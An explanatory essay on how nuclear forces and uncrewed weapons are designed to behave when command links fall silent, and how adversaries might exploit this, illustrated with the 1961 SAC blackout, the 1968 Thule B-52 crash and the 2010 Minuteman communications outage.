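# How an attacker can exploit what weapons do when command links go silent

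## What a weapon should do when its orders stop

A missile crew, submarine or drone that takes its orders over a communications link also needs an instruction for when the link goes silent. Armed forces have to set that instruction beforehand, in standing orders or in software, because nobody can send a new one once the link is gone. Nuclear-armed states have worked on this problem since the 1950s and have reached different answers. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a backup launch system for use after an attack on its leaders, while the United States requires its forces to wait for a presidential order. Designers of uncrewed aircraft now face the same problem and must choose a lost-link behaviour, which is what the aircraft does on its own when it loses its control signal. An enemy who knows or guesses the instruction can try to trigger it by silencing the link.

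### Silence at the receiving end

A crew that hears nothing cannot tell why from the silence alone. Its commanders may be dead, they may be alive but transmitting on a jammed channel, a part may have failed, or headquarters may have nothing to send. In October 2010, a loose circuit card cut the US Air Force off from 50 of its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016) lists this episode alongside several false alarms that computers caused at the American warning centre. It also quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann's observation that if something can happen by accident, somebody can often cause it on purpose.

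When a crew expects radio messages at short intervals and they stop, it can rule out the possibility that headquarters has nothing to say. From September to December 1958, for example, the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52 bombers continuously in the air from a base in Maine, and the crews received frequent messages that required no answer, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. If such messages stop, a crew still cannot tell whether headquarters has been destroyed, its signals are being jammed, or the receiver is broken.

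Since the crew cannot settle the cause, its rule has to cover all of them. Under a default-to-launch rule, a force strikes, or gains authority to strike, when it has lost contact with its command and any other set conditions hold. Under a default-to-hold rule, a force does not strike unless it receives a valid order. Induced silence is a loss of contact that an adversary causes on purpose, whether or not the commanders are still alive. What each rule produces depends on facts that the crew cannot see:

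| | Silence is real: the attack has come and nobody is left to give orders | Silence is induced: an enemy has cut the link, the commanders are alive and no attack has come | Silence is induced to cover a real attack: the commanders are alive but cannot get an order out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-to-launch | The force strikes, as its designers intended | The force strikes, or gains authority to strike, in answer to nothing (false trigger) | The force strikes, as its designers intended |
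| Default-to-hold | The force does nothing, although its commanders would have ordered a strike (paralysis) | The force waits, as its designers intended | The force does nothing, although its commanders want it to strike (paralysis) |

A false trigger occurs when a default-to-launch system acts although the attack it is meant to answer has not happened. Paralysis occurs when a default-to-hold system does nothing although its commanders would have ordered it to act. Both errors can happen without an enemy, because a fault can look enough like a loss of command to cause either one.

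### Always and never

Designers of nuclear command systems have faced this pair of errors for decades. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called it the always/never dilemma. In his 1992 formulation, which Futter quotes, leaders want to be confident that the weapons "will always work when directed", and just as confident that nobody will ever use them without authorised direction.

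The two demands conflict. In his Senate testimony, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) gave the example of giving lower ranks the ability to fire. This can thwart an enemy who plans a first strike, but it raises the risk that somebody fires without authority or in the confusion of battle. He also distinguished a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent". Both do nothing when they break. The worry about impotence is that an adversary who expects it has a strong reason to strike first and early in a crisis.

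American officials put numbers on parts of both demands. For the "never" demand, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a warhead in normal conditions have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance, over its lifetime, of detonating before it receives its enabling and arming signals. For a weapon in an accident, the limit is one in a million. These limits apply to hardware and do not cover a crew that fires a working weapon because it wrongly believes its government has been destroyed.

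The figures for whether weapons will always work when ordered are less certain. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 testing instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The command asks the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit a weapon in time. It also grades the radio link between its airborne launch-control aircraft and the missile fields, rating 99 percent connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96 percent as unacceptable. But it leaves the probability for orders and crews out of its reliability figures for weapons, so on Hayes's reading the overall chance that an order leads to a strike remains unknown. General John Hyten, then head of the command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force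 once in 27 months, though he could not really explain why the system worked so well. That peacetime record reveals little about how the links would hold up under attack, and Hayes thinks the command's methods may overstate how they would perform in war.

Specialists also describe this tension as one between positive and negative control. Positive control, as Futter defines it, ensures that weapons will work and that their owners can use them in all circumstances. Negative control ensures that nobody uses them by accident or without authority. Paralysis is a failure of positive control. A false trigger is harder to classify, because a force that follows its standing instruction exactly has some authority to act. But it is mistaken about the facts, and negative control has to prevent such mistakes as well as mutiny and theft.

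The vocabulary has a trap in it. "Positive Control" was also the name of a procedure for American bombers, which President Eisenhower approved in 1958, according to Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*. Bombers could take off on a warning and fly to holding points near the Arctic, but they needed a further order to go on and attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written that year for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the "Fail Safe" idea behind it: crews learned before take-off that they must turn for home at a set point on the route if they had not heard the "go" word. In tests the word had reached 95 percent of the aircraft. The other 5 percent, in a real war, would have turned back in spite of the order. A procedure with "positive" in its name was therefore a default-to-hold rule, and a good part of its purpose was negative control. (The Department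 of Defense uses the phrase in yet another sense, for secure custody of the weapons.)

### How an enemy can cause the silence

An enemy can cut off a weapon's orders in three broad ways: jamming, cyberattack and decapitation. These differ in what they leave intact and how soon the victim can recover.

Jamming drowns a radio signal in interference so that the receiver cannot pick out the message. The commanders and weapons survive, and usually the radios do too. Contact can return as soon as the jammer stops, the victim destroys it, or the two ends find another frequency or route. States have prepared to use jamming on a large scale. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War American programme that combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials discovered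 it through espionage. Nuclear explosions can also disrupt communications as a side effect. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* states that this disruption would last minutes to hours for some American systems.

A cyberattack targets the computers that carry, check or display the messages. People and weapons again survive, and the equipment may be undamaged too. The length of the silence is much harder to predict than with jamming. Lindsay points out that victims can often repair the effects once they have found them, but finding them takes longer, and an intruder has a strong reason to stay hidden because a victim who learns of the weakness will fix it. He also stresses that it is difficult to gain remote access to a nuclear command network at all. Even after a repair, operators who have found one intrusion have reason to doubt the next message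 on their screens.

Decapitation is an attack meant to kill or cut off the people entitled to give orders. It can leave the weapons and their crews unharmed. In the late 1970s American planners began to worry that a Soviet strike on the national leadership might leave the arsenal "intact but useless", in the words of Anderson's chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*. Communications can return when jamming stops, but if a commander is killed, a successor must take office, reach the forces and prove to them that the authority is genuine. In the United States the line of succession runs from the vice-president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear war, even if they survived its opening and could be reached.

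Decapitation also makes real silence hard to distinguish from induced silence, because the commanders are gone and an enemy caused their loss. If the enemy used conventional bombs or assassins, a launch by a default-to-launch system meant to answer a nuclear attack would still be falsely triggered.

### Missing orders and forged orders

Futter divides cyberattacks on nuclear forces into disabling attacks, which stop systems from working or orders from arriving, and enabling attacks, which help cause a launch or explosion, for instance through a false order or a false warning of attack.

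Against false orders, designers have a strong defence in authentication codes. Anderson gives a toy version. A commander and a subordinate agree that an order will be a three-digit number, that even numbers mean an attack on one country and odd numbers an attack on another, and that any genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 337. The genuine orders are therefore 12, 349 and 686. An enemy who has taken over the channel and knows the scheme, but not the secret key, has a 1 in 337 chance of passing off an invented order. (The toy has a hole: an enemy who intercepts a genuine 12, and knows what it means, can add 337 and redirect the attack to the other country. Real codes have to stop altered messages as well as invented ones.)

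Authentication codes don't protect against silence, because an attacker needs no key to block a message and a message that never arrives has no code to check. When a force waits for orders, forging an order is hard and blocking one may be fairly easy, but blocking cannot by itself make the force fire. If silence instead counts towards a launch, jamming becomes an enabling attack in Futter's terms, and an enemy can do it without breaking any code.

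### Gates, delays and substitute commanders

Designers have rarely been willing to let silence alone determine what a weapon does, and their systems fall somewhere between the two defaults. Generalising is risky, though, because Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) found that national nuclear command systems differ technically and share no performance standards, and because the public record is fullest for the United States.

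One common addition is a gate, a further condition that must be met before silence leads to action. The obvious condition is that sensors have detected nuclear explosions. Burr relates that in July 1960 planners at the US National Security Council doubted that the country should ever launch missiles on the basis of a warning system alone, and asked for a reliable "bomb alarm" that would report actual hits. They were thinking of launch decisions made by living leaders, but the same evidence can serve as a gate in a system that acts without them. This makes a false trigger less likely, because an enemy or a fault would have to produce false signs of explosions as well as silence, but it also adds a part that can fail. Lindsay notes that intruders could disable an automatic deterrent by disconnecting the sensors that detect an incoming attack, in which case a system set to launch by default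 would stay idle, just like one that waits for orders.

A delay between the loss of contact and any irreversible step leaves time to restore a jammed link or fix a loose circuit card. The bomber procedure included such a delay, because a crew flying to the holding point could still turn back. The Air Force argued in 1958 that this allowed it to send up bombers on a doubtful radar warning when it would not want to fire missiles. Missiles have no such delay after launch, so any waiting has to happen on the ground, where an incoming attack may destroy them.

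Governments can also arrange for somebody else to give the order. During the Cold War, the Strategic Air Command ran the American bombers and missiles. Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen* reported that it kept a general in the air on twelve-hour shifts, in a converted tanker full of radios, in case bombs destroyed its centres on the ground. Another method dates from 1979, when Blakley and Shamir independently worked out how to divide a secret among several people. In Anderson's illustration, the unlock code is a point on an axis. The designer draws a random line through it and gives each cabinet minister one point on that line. Any number of lines can pass through a single point, so one minister alone learns nothing useful, but two can reconstruct the line and find the code where it crosses the axis. Substitutes can also create what Feaver and Geers call the problem of "multiple presidents".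 If links to senior officials come back and fail again during a crisis, more than one person may believe they are in charge.

Predelegation avoids that by leaving the president in office and giving subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. Eisenhower's instructions of 1957 allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a lawful stand-in. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held authority of this kind. Feaver and Geers see an advantage in the president's ability to take command back when communications return, although they expect that to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Their main objection is that a commander who must be able to act when every link is down needs everything required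 to give a launch order, and so could also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain, despite codes that would stop an outside forger. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, adds that delegating early in a crisis endangers stability between the two sides.

A predelegated commander may also decide not to fire, so the written rule is a poor guide to behaviour here. Weiner (2023) describes a widespread belief that deterrence fails "safe", with cooler heads choosing restraint when warnings prove false or equipment breaks. The opposing view is that disaster was avoided in the past by coincidence. Strict rules may not hold either. Feaver told the Senate that the harder senior leaders try to restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason those subordinates have to devise workarounds that the leaders may never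 hear of.

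## The 1961 communications blackout at Strategic Air Command

On the night of 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), near Omaha, Nebraska, lost contact with the radars that watched for Soviet missiles and with the command in Colorado that passed on their warnings. For a few minutes, its officers had to consider whether a nuclear war had begun. They moved bombers to the runways but did not launch them. The cause was a fault at a single point in the telephone network.

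SAC and the Pentagon kept the episode secret until the following spring, when the Washington Star published Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962). The article dates the episode only to "late last fall". The exact date comes from Philips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, which, wherever sources disagree, follows *The limits of safety*, a study of American nuclear accidents by the political scientist Sagan. Fryklund and Philips agree on the outline but differ on how SAC learned that the radars were safe.

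### What headquarters saw

The radars belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Two sites were working by then, at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study. (Philips counts a third, Fylingdales in England, but it did not start operating until September 1963.) Both sent their data to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs. NORAD's computers forwarded the data to Omaha, along with each site's operating status.

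At 5 a.m., by Fryklund's account, lights on a signal board in Omaha showed that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. When the officers tried to check with Colorado Springs, those lines were dead too. An enemy planning a massive attack had good reason to destroy the radars first, and missiles that had crossed the Arctic could land within 15 minutes. An equipment failure seemed hardly more likely than an attack, because duplicate circuits were meant to make it impossible to lose the radars and Colorado Springs together. But intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations, even though the Berlin crisis was at its height, and judged that a Soviet attack at that time could only wound the United States and would end in the Soviet Union's destruction.

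An earlier false alarm had been easier to judge. On 5 October 1960 the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, and Ray says the staff dismissed it because the system predicted no impacts. People can check whether a false signal makes sense, but the officers in Omaha in 1961 had only dead lines and no such signal to check.

General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, used to say that "without communications, all I command is my desk", a remark recorded in Strategic Air Command's *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991). That night headquarters lost contact with its sources of warning, but Power could still command his bombers because the red telephone to the bases worked. He used it to order every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway and prepare to take off. The crews had hydrogen bombs and target lists aboard. According to Philips, they also had instructions not to take off without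 further orders.

Contact returned after slightly more than four minutes. Headquarters let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's first order, half of SAC's bombers were ready to go. BMEWS was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' warning. A commander who wanted his bombers ready before the first missile landed therefore had about two and a half minutes to decide, or less if the radars were lost before they could send a warning.

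It is less clear how SAC established that Thule was intact. Fryklund reports only that the lines came back. Philips writes that headquarters reached a B-52 bomber circling near Thule, whose crew radioed the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, claims that a bomber's contact with one of the radar sites averted a response altogether. That seems too strong, since the lines were down for only about four minutes and Power had not ordered a take-off. Fryklund doesn't mention a bomber, but this is weak evidence that none was involved, because he relied on Pentagon officials and the watch over Thule was secret.

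### One weak point behind several routes

On paper, BMEWS was well protected against a broken line. Data from Thule travelled by two routes. One used a submarine cable to Newfoundland and then microwave relays through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, where commercial circuits took over. Clear also had two routes. All four ended at Colorado Springs, and SAC received its information about the radars from there.

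Fryklund reported that the lines meant to back one another up all ran through one point, where the trouble occurred. This is a common cause, a single event or attack that defeats several safeguards thought to be independent. The design mistake is clear, but accounts differ on what broke. Philips blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung blames an AT&T switch. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014) blames a telephone technician's mistake at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. The Pentagon declined to publish the cause.

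SAC kept the blackout secret partly for fear of alarming the public and partly to fix the fault before an enemy could exploit it. Anyone who knew where the lines met could have caused the same blackout with one act of sabotage. Fryklund wrote that by April 1962 the lines no longer ran together anywhere.

### Turning back and carrying on

Even if Power had ordered a take-off, the bombers would have turned for home at their set point unless they heard the "go" word. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, Power or a deputy would pick one of scores of prepared war plans and send it to some or all of about 70 bases. The crews would then head for their targets by way of a "Fail Safe" point that changed with every mission. According to Fryklund, SAC and the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to investigate before any final "go", and the president would have made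 that decision.

An enemy who had caused the 1961 blackout on purpose would therefore have gained little. Cutting the warning lines put bombers on runways, and a more nervous commander might have launched them, but the enemy would still have had to forge a valid order to make them attack. Jamming offered more to an enemy who really was attacking. If he could block the "go" signal after the bombers had left, he would paralyze the retaliation, because bombers that didn't receive the signal would turn back.

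If the crews had orders to continue unless recalled, bombers sent up on a false alarm would need to receive a message to stop, and jamming or a broken radio would send them on to their targets. If a recall reached the same share of bombers as the "go" order had in the Air Force's tests, five in every hundred would miss it and start a war with a country that had done nothing. Under the turn-back rule, the same failure rate would only weaken a retaliation. Jamming would raise the failure rate under either rule.

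An enemy could cause the false trigger unintentionally. Soviet air defenders who saw bombers approaching would have had good reason to jam the bombers' radios. Under the turn-back rule, jamming before the "go" arrived would have sent the aircraft home. If the crews had instead been told to continue unless recalled, the same jamming would have helped cause the bombing of the Soviet Union by blocking the recall.

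### Telling a dead link from a destroyed station

The turn-back rule gave SAC time to find out whether an attack was real, and at Thule SAC used an aircraft to check. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004) describes a mission called Hard Head, in which a nuclear-armed B-52 circled continuously above the base so that its crew could keep the base and its radar in sight. If the ground links failed, headquarters could radio the crew to ask whether the station was still standing. The Canadian files in University of Toronto Libraries' *Hard Head* (1962) begin in January 1962, two months after the blackout, so the bomber in Philips's account may have been on another airborne-alert flight that passed nearby.

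The other check was the Bomb Alarm System, which Western Union built for the Air Force to report nuclear explosions automatically to NORAD and other command centres. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* dates its operation from 1961, but NORAD's historical summary says it began on 1 September 1962, after tests that August. The NORAD summary is the better guide because it is the contemporary record. If the system started then, it came too late to help during the blackout. It had sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the radar sites at Thule and Clear. NORAD also wanted sensors at Fylingdales, but recommended postponing a firm decision while it looked for a way to cut the high cost of leased circuits.

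The alarm distinguished a loss of contact from a detonation. According to Philips, a green light meant a sensor was working and in contact; yellow meant it had stopped working or lost contact for any reason other than a nuclear explosion; and red meant it had registered the flash of one. The circuit was designed to send the red signal in the instant before the blast destroyed the sensor. computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) notes that the network monitored the health of its sensors continuously. A repeat of the 1961 fault would at worst have turned the Thule light yellow, whereas a nuclear strike on the base should have turned it red.

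The alarm was a much better gate than silence alone. But it showed the same yellow light whether an enemy had cut or jammed the lines or a motor had failed. A yellow light also did not prove that the base was safe, because saboteurs or conventional bombs could destroy a radar without a nuclear flash.

### False red lights in 1965

In November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. Every bomb alarm that lost contact should have shown yellow, but two in different cities showed red because of circuit errors. Philips observes that, to anyone watching the display, the pattern was consistent with a power failure caused by nuclear explosions. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

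The power cut caused the loss of contact and, because of the bad wiring, also set off the red lights that were supposed to show whether an explosion had caused it. Under a rule that allowed a strike after lost contact and any red light, the power cut alone would have met both conditions, without anyone imitating an explosion. Requiring red lights from two cities would not have helped, since two cities showed them.

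### The bomber that could have imitated an attack

The check from the air had a different weakness. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 with the call sign HOBO 28 took off carrying four thermonuclear bombs. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Nuclear Safety* (1969) calls the flight a 24-hour airborne alert mission, but it was the Thule monitor, by then code-named Butterknife. Fire broke out on board, and the pilot prepared for an emergency landing at Thule, but the crew had to bail out without time to contact SAC headquarters. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosive in the bombs went off and spread plutonium, and an Air Force team worked around the clock to scrape the contaminated residue from the ice (National Security Archive, 2025).

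There was no nuclear explosion. According to Philips, though, nobody could then guarantee that these weapons were "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the explosive at one point would not set off a nuclear reaction. His account of what might have followed turns on the three ways NORAD had of checking on Thule: a direct radio link, the bomb alarm, and radio relayed through the bomber. The readings to be expected from each are these:

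| Event | Direct link to Thule | Bomb alarm at Thule | Bomber overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault cuts the base's communications | Dead | Yellow, or green if its own circuit survives | Reports the base intact |
| A nuclear attack destroys the base and the bomber | Dead | Red | Silent |
| The bomber crashes without a nuclear explosion | Working | Green | Silent |
| The bomber crashes and one of its bombs explodes with nuclear force, near enough to cut the base's links | Dead | Red | Silent |

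The second and fourth rows have the same readings. NORAD's staff would have seen three checks indicate an attack, although one burning aircraft had caused all three results. Philips thinks this would have happened even with an explosion seven miles out, and more certainly with one closer to the base.

SAC knew that it had a bomber there and might have suspected an accident, but the White House may not have known. The map of airborne-alert routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule, and Philips writes that the route had apparently changed without anyone informing the White House. An isolated explosion in Greenland would also have looked odd if the alarms across the United States stayed green, but SAC's officers in 1961 had expected the loss of a warning radar to be the first sign of an attack. An accident could therefore have looked like the start of a war. That doesn't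 show that anyone would have launched in response, because the bombers would still have needed their "go" order.

Wentworth relays a second-hand recollection that the bomb alarm did send a false signal that day because the crashing bomber hit its cable, and that SAC believed for some time that a nuclear bomb had struck Thule. The story is uncorroborated, and it is hard to see how a crash seven miles out on the ice could have severed a cable at the base.

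Sagan uses the nuclear record to dispute the view that back-ups, disciplined staff and learning from mistakes make dangerous organisations reliable. The Thule monitor supports his case. SAC had added the bomber as a further check on the radar, but because it carried nuclear bombs, a single accident could corrupt all the checks at once. Crews did not need nuclear weapons to watch a radar station. The day after the crash, SAC ordered the weapons off its airborne-alert aircraft. Kristensen found that a Thule monitor mission was still flying in 1969, but with unarmed aircraft and on a route outside Greenland's airspace.

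## American forces that wait for a launch order

The officers in Omaha in 1961 lost their sources of warning but could still telephone their bombers. An enemy who wanted to paralyse American forces would instead attack the links that carry orders from the president to the crews.

Bruce Blair received messages over those links in the early 1970s, as a Minuteman missile officer in an underground launch centre in Montana. He later became a scholar of nuclear command and a founder of Global Zero, a group that opposes nuclear weapons. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a midnight message from the Pentagon during the Middle East war of 1973, telling his crew to get ready to fire. They took the keys and codes out of the safe, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited. The launch order never came, and they did not fire.

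### From the president to the crew

Blair describes the American launch process minute by minute for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive. Satellites detect the launch within a minute. By the fourth minute the warning teams must report how confident they are that the attack is real, and by about the ninth the president has joined the call. An officer in the Pentagon's war room takes a minute to brief him on the threat and his options, and he then has about six minutes to decide.

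The president identifies himself to the war room with a code, but he does not hold the launch codes, which the military has always kept. The war room writes the order in a standard format, about half the length of a tweet, and sends it directly to the submarines, missile crews and bombers. The order contains the war plan, the launch time, codes that prove it is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Missile crews check it against their own codes, set the targets, unlock the missiles and transmit the launch signal. In drills, Blair and his crewmate did all this in one to two minutes. A submarine crew makes the same check, then brings the boat up to a depth of about 150 feet and starts the missiles' guidance gyroscopes, so its first missile launches more than ten minutes after the first silo missile.

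A missing message can stop the process at four points:

| Missing message | Immediate result | What could still get the order through |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of the attack, to the president | He cannot order a launch before the warheads land | He or a successor can order one afterwards, if the links survive |
| The president's decision, to the war room | No order goes out | A lawful successor can decide |
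| The order, to the crews | The crews hold | Another command post, on the ground or in the air, can send it |
| The launch signal, from a crew to its missiles | The missiles stay in their silos | Another launch centre, or an aircraft, can send the signal |

Some kinds of weapons can tolerate a much longer delay in the launch order than others. In Blair's timeline, the last Minuteman leaves its silo in the 27th minute, and the first Russian warheads land between the 27th and the 30th. If jamming held up the order for five minutes, some missiles would therefore still be in their silos when the warheads landed, even if the president was alive and had made his decision. A submarine at sea could receive the same order hours late and still carry it out.

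### Locks that need a message to open

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters the right code. Its purpose is negative control, which means preventing unauthorized use, for example by a thief or a mutinous crew. But the lock also makes cutting communications a more effective way to prevent a launch. A crew with unlocked weapons and no orders holds its fire because the rules require it, and in the last resort could break them. If the weapons are locked and the code has to arrive over the command link along with the order, a crew that loses the link cannot fire even when it is certain that its country is under attack.

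For this reason American missile submarines went without the locks for decades. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense when the locks came in, explained that contact with a boat deep underwater might break off before the code got through. In 1988 *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, ran two opposing articles on how well the president could reach the submarines, and Kelley, a defence contractor's employee, quoted McNamara's explanation in one of them. A Navy commodore confirmed to Congress in 1985 that procedure, but no mechanism, prevented a submarine crew from firing without a presidential order. A captain could not have launched without his crew's cooperation. Blair's later description of the launch order includes unlock codes and makes no exception for submarines, which suggests that the exemption has ended. If so, submarine crews now depend on the link for the unlock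 code as well as the order.

### How few warheads it would take

In the 1980s John Steinbruner, Ashton Carter and Blair, who all published on the subject through the Brookings Institution, argued that the Soviet Union might escape retaliation, even if most American weapons survived, by destroying the means of ordering their use. Blair estimated that a few dozen warheads aimed at the right command posts and transmitters would be enough. By his count, the United States still keeps about a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch.

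Blair's argument starts with his own launch centre, which was six storeys underground and hung from shock absorbers. Blast from Soviet warheads could still have wrecked it, along with the four others in the squadron that could have taken over its missiles. The attack would probably also have cut any surviving centre's lines to higher command and destroyed most of the higher command posts. That left Looking Glass, the aircraft that carried Strategic Air Command's airborne general. Its most reliable radios were short-range, and nuclear explosions would have disrupted the long-range ones. Its three-mile trailing antenna tended to jam as it unwound. Blair, who also worked for a time as a support officer for the aircraft, remembers near-panic in the unit when studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would burn out the plane's controls within minutes.

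The estimate assumes that the United States waits out the first strike instead of launching on warning, that the attacker knows which few dozen places matter and hits them at almost the same time, and that nobody can restore enough of the network in time. Blair thought the network would collapse within minutes or hours and stay down, although the submarines could last for months. Some of the technical part of the estimate came from calculation, and engineers have since protected the command aircraft against power surges.

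The definition of paralysis matters most. The plans that Blair rehearsed called for a series of coordinated orders over two simulated days, and a few dozen warheads might well have made that impossible. But to escape retaliation, an attacker would have had to block every route by which a launch order could reach any submarine, and no Soviet planner could have been sure of doing that. The 1980s argument makes a convincing case that the United States could not have fought a controlled nuclear war, but a weaker one that a Soviet first strike would have gone unanswered.

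### A one-way link to submarines

Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a submerged submarine can receive only very low frequencies. The Navy's main system, VLF, reaches about 30 feet down, and a boat has to trail a long antenna near the surface to use it. Extremely low frequency (ELF) signals reach normal patrol depth, but Kelley put their rate at roughly one three-letter group every 15 minutes, enough to tell a crew to raise an antenna.

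The crew answers neither signal, because transmitting could give away the boat's position. Kelley considered this a grave weakness because a president could not learn whether the order had arrived, whether the boat still existed or whether it had fired. He predicted that, as the links failed, commanders would be able to order only massive retaliation. The other author, retired Rear Admiral Holland, replied that people raised on the telephone wrongly assume nobody is listening unless they hear an answer. He compared the broadcasts to the farm prices that hog farmers hear on the morning radio.

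The two men also disagreed about how long the transmitters would survive. Holland wrote that an enemy would need many high-altitude explosions around the globe to disable all the ground stations. Kelley could cite the Navy, which had told government auditors that those stations would have little or no endurance in a nuclear war. The other transmitters were aboard TACAMO aircraft, which the Navy had kept flying continuously since 1973 to relay orders by VLF. Holland thought these aircraft were nearly impossible to attack because they flew random patterns over the ocean and stayed silent except for tests. Kelley pointed out that they would eventually need fuel, fresh crews and a clear runway. Both could be right if the aircraft survived the opening attack but had nowhere to land a day later.

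Holland's better argument was that the submarines did not have to fire before an attack landed, so an order that arrived late was still useful. He added that an attack could hardly leave the United States without a leader, because it has a lawful line of succession. However, a successor would still have to reach a transmitter.

The Navy did have submarine crews respond to silence on one channel. The ELF signal was continuous, and if it stopped, crews were to come up and listen on other channels. Kelley warned that a single strike, saboteur or malfunction could silence it. Losing the signal could not make a submarine fire, but it could bring every submarine nearer the surface, where an enemy had a better chance of finding it.

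### Repairs and the openings they made

American governments adopted several remedies for paralysis, and each gave an attacker something new to work on.

The oldest arrangement is Eisenhower's predelegation of authority to order nuclear strikes. In a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) notes that Schlosser obtained declassified documents setting out its terms under successive presidents. According to Blair's later summary, the authority applied if communications had failed or the country's leaders were out of action, and if an identified enemy had made confirmed nuclear strikes on American or allied territory or forces. Senior commanders passed the authority down to officers of roughly two-star rank, including the general aboard Looking Glass. One recipient, later deputy head of Strategic Air Command, told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out attack.

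The missile crews still waited for an order, but their generals were under a default-to-launch rule with a gate, which gave them authority to strike when silence coincided with nuclear explosions. An enemy who fired a few nuclear weapons and jammed the president's links could have moved the decision from a living president, who might have wanted a limited reply, to an officer who had heard nothing for hours and could strike as he chose. Feaver and Geers trace such authority only as far as Gerald Ford, while Blair extends it to Ronald Reagan. Blair says President Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, withdrew it in about 1993 but left the launch codes spread among the military. His evidence is conversations with senior generals and a confirmation from Perry. He expected the question of delegating this authority to return as relations with Russia worsened.

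Airborne command posts can survive an attack that destroys the fixed ones if they are already in the air. They must also carry the codes to be useful. Blair wrote in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that careless handling aboard one such aircraft in 1993 gave unauthorised people access to the book of unlock codes.

The Emergency Rocket Communications System was a small group of Air Force rockets that, from 1963, carried a radio repeater instead of a warhead. The first were Blue Scouts, and later ones were Minuteman missiles. A commander could record a launch order, fire the rocket and broadcast the order over the missile fields from the edge of space. The rockets could deliver an order after telephone lines and ground transmitters had been destroyed, but a person still had to decide to launch them, so they were no help if decapitation left nobody with the authority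 to do so. The Air Force retired the system after the first President Bush reduced the nuclear alert in 1991. The Soviet Union also built command rockets, as part of Perimeter.

Minuteman silos have radio receivers so that an aircraft can launch the missiles directly if their crews are dead. Air Force Magazine reported in 2020 that crews must send their missiles a kind of stand-down signal every six hours, and that if the signal is more than ten minutes late, the missiles start listening for a launch command from an aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explained that the missiles would still need a valid launch code from outside, so this is not the automatic doomsday device some readers took it for. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot, added that any other launch centre could respond in place of a silent one, and that no command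 aircraft were routinely in the air to send a launch command.

Silence at a silo thus does not launch a missile, but it changes who can order a launch. According to Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, the ground centres normally block launch commands from the air continuously, and the block lifts if they go quiet. Designers wanted this because an enemy could otherwise disable fifty missiles by destroying five launch centres. But it also means that anyone able to silence the ground centres has removed one of the obstacles to a forged order.

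### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, all five launch centres of a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of the squadron's missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the problem, and then put all 50 missiles under one centre.

The centres take turns checking each missile's status. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman as saying that one of them "didn't wait to take its turn" that morning. Its messages collided with the others' and jammed the whole channel. An Air Force investigation traced the error to an improperly seated circuit card in one centre's computer. Borja found that a loose card had caused similar trouble in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made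 then. In 2011 it spent more than $10 million on new software and on hardware to detect such jamming and keep the cards in place. The five centres were supposed to cover for one another, but they shared a channel, so a single loose card caused the loss of all five.

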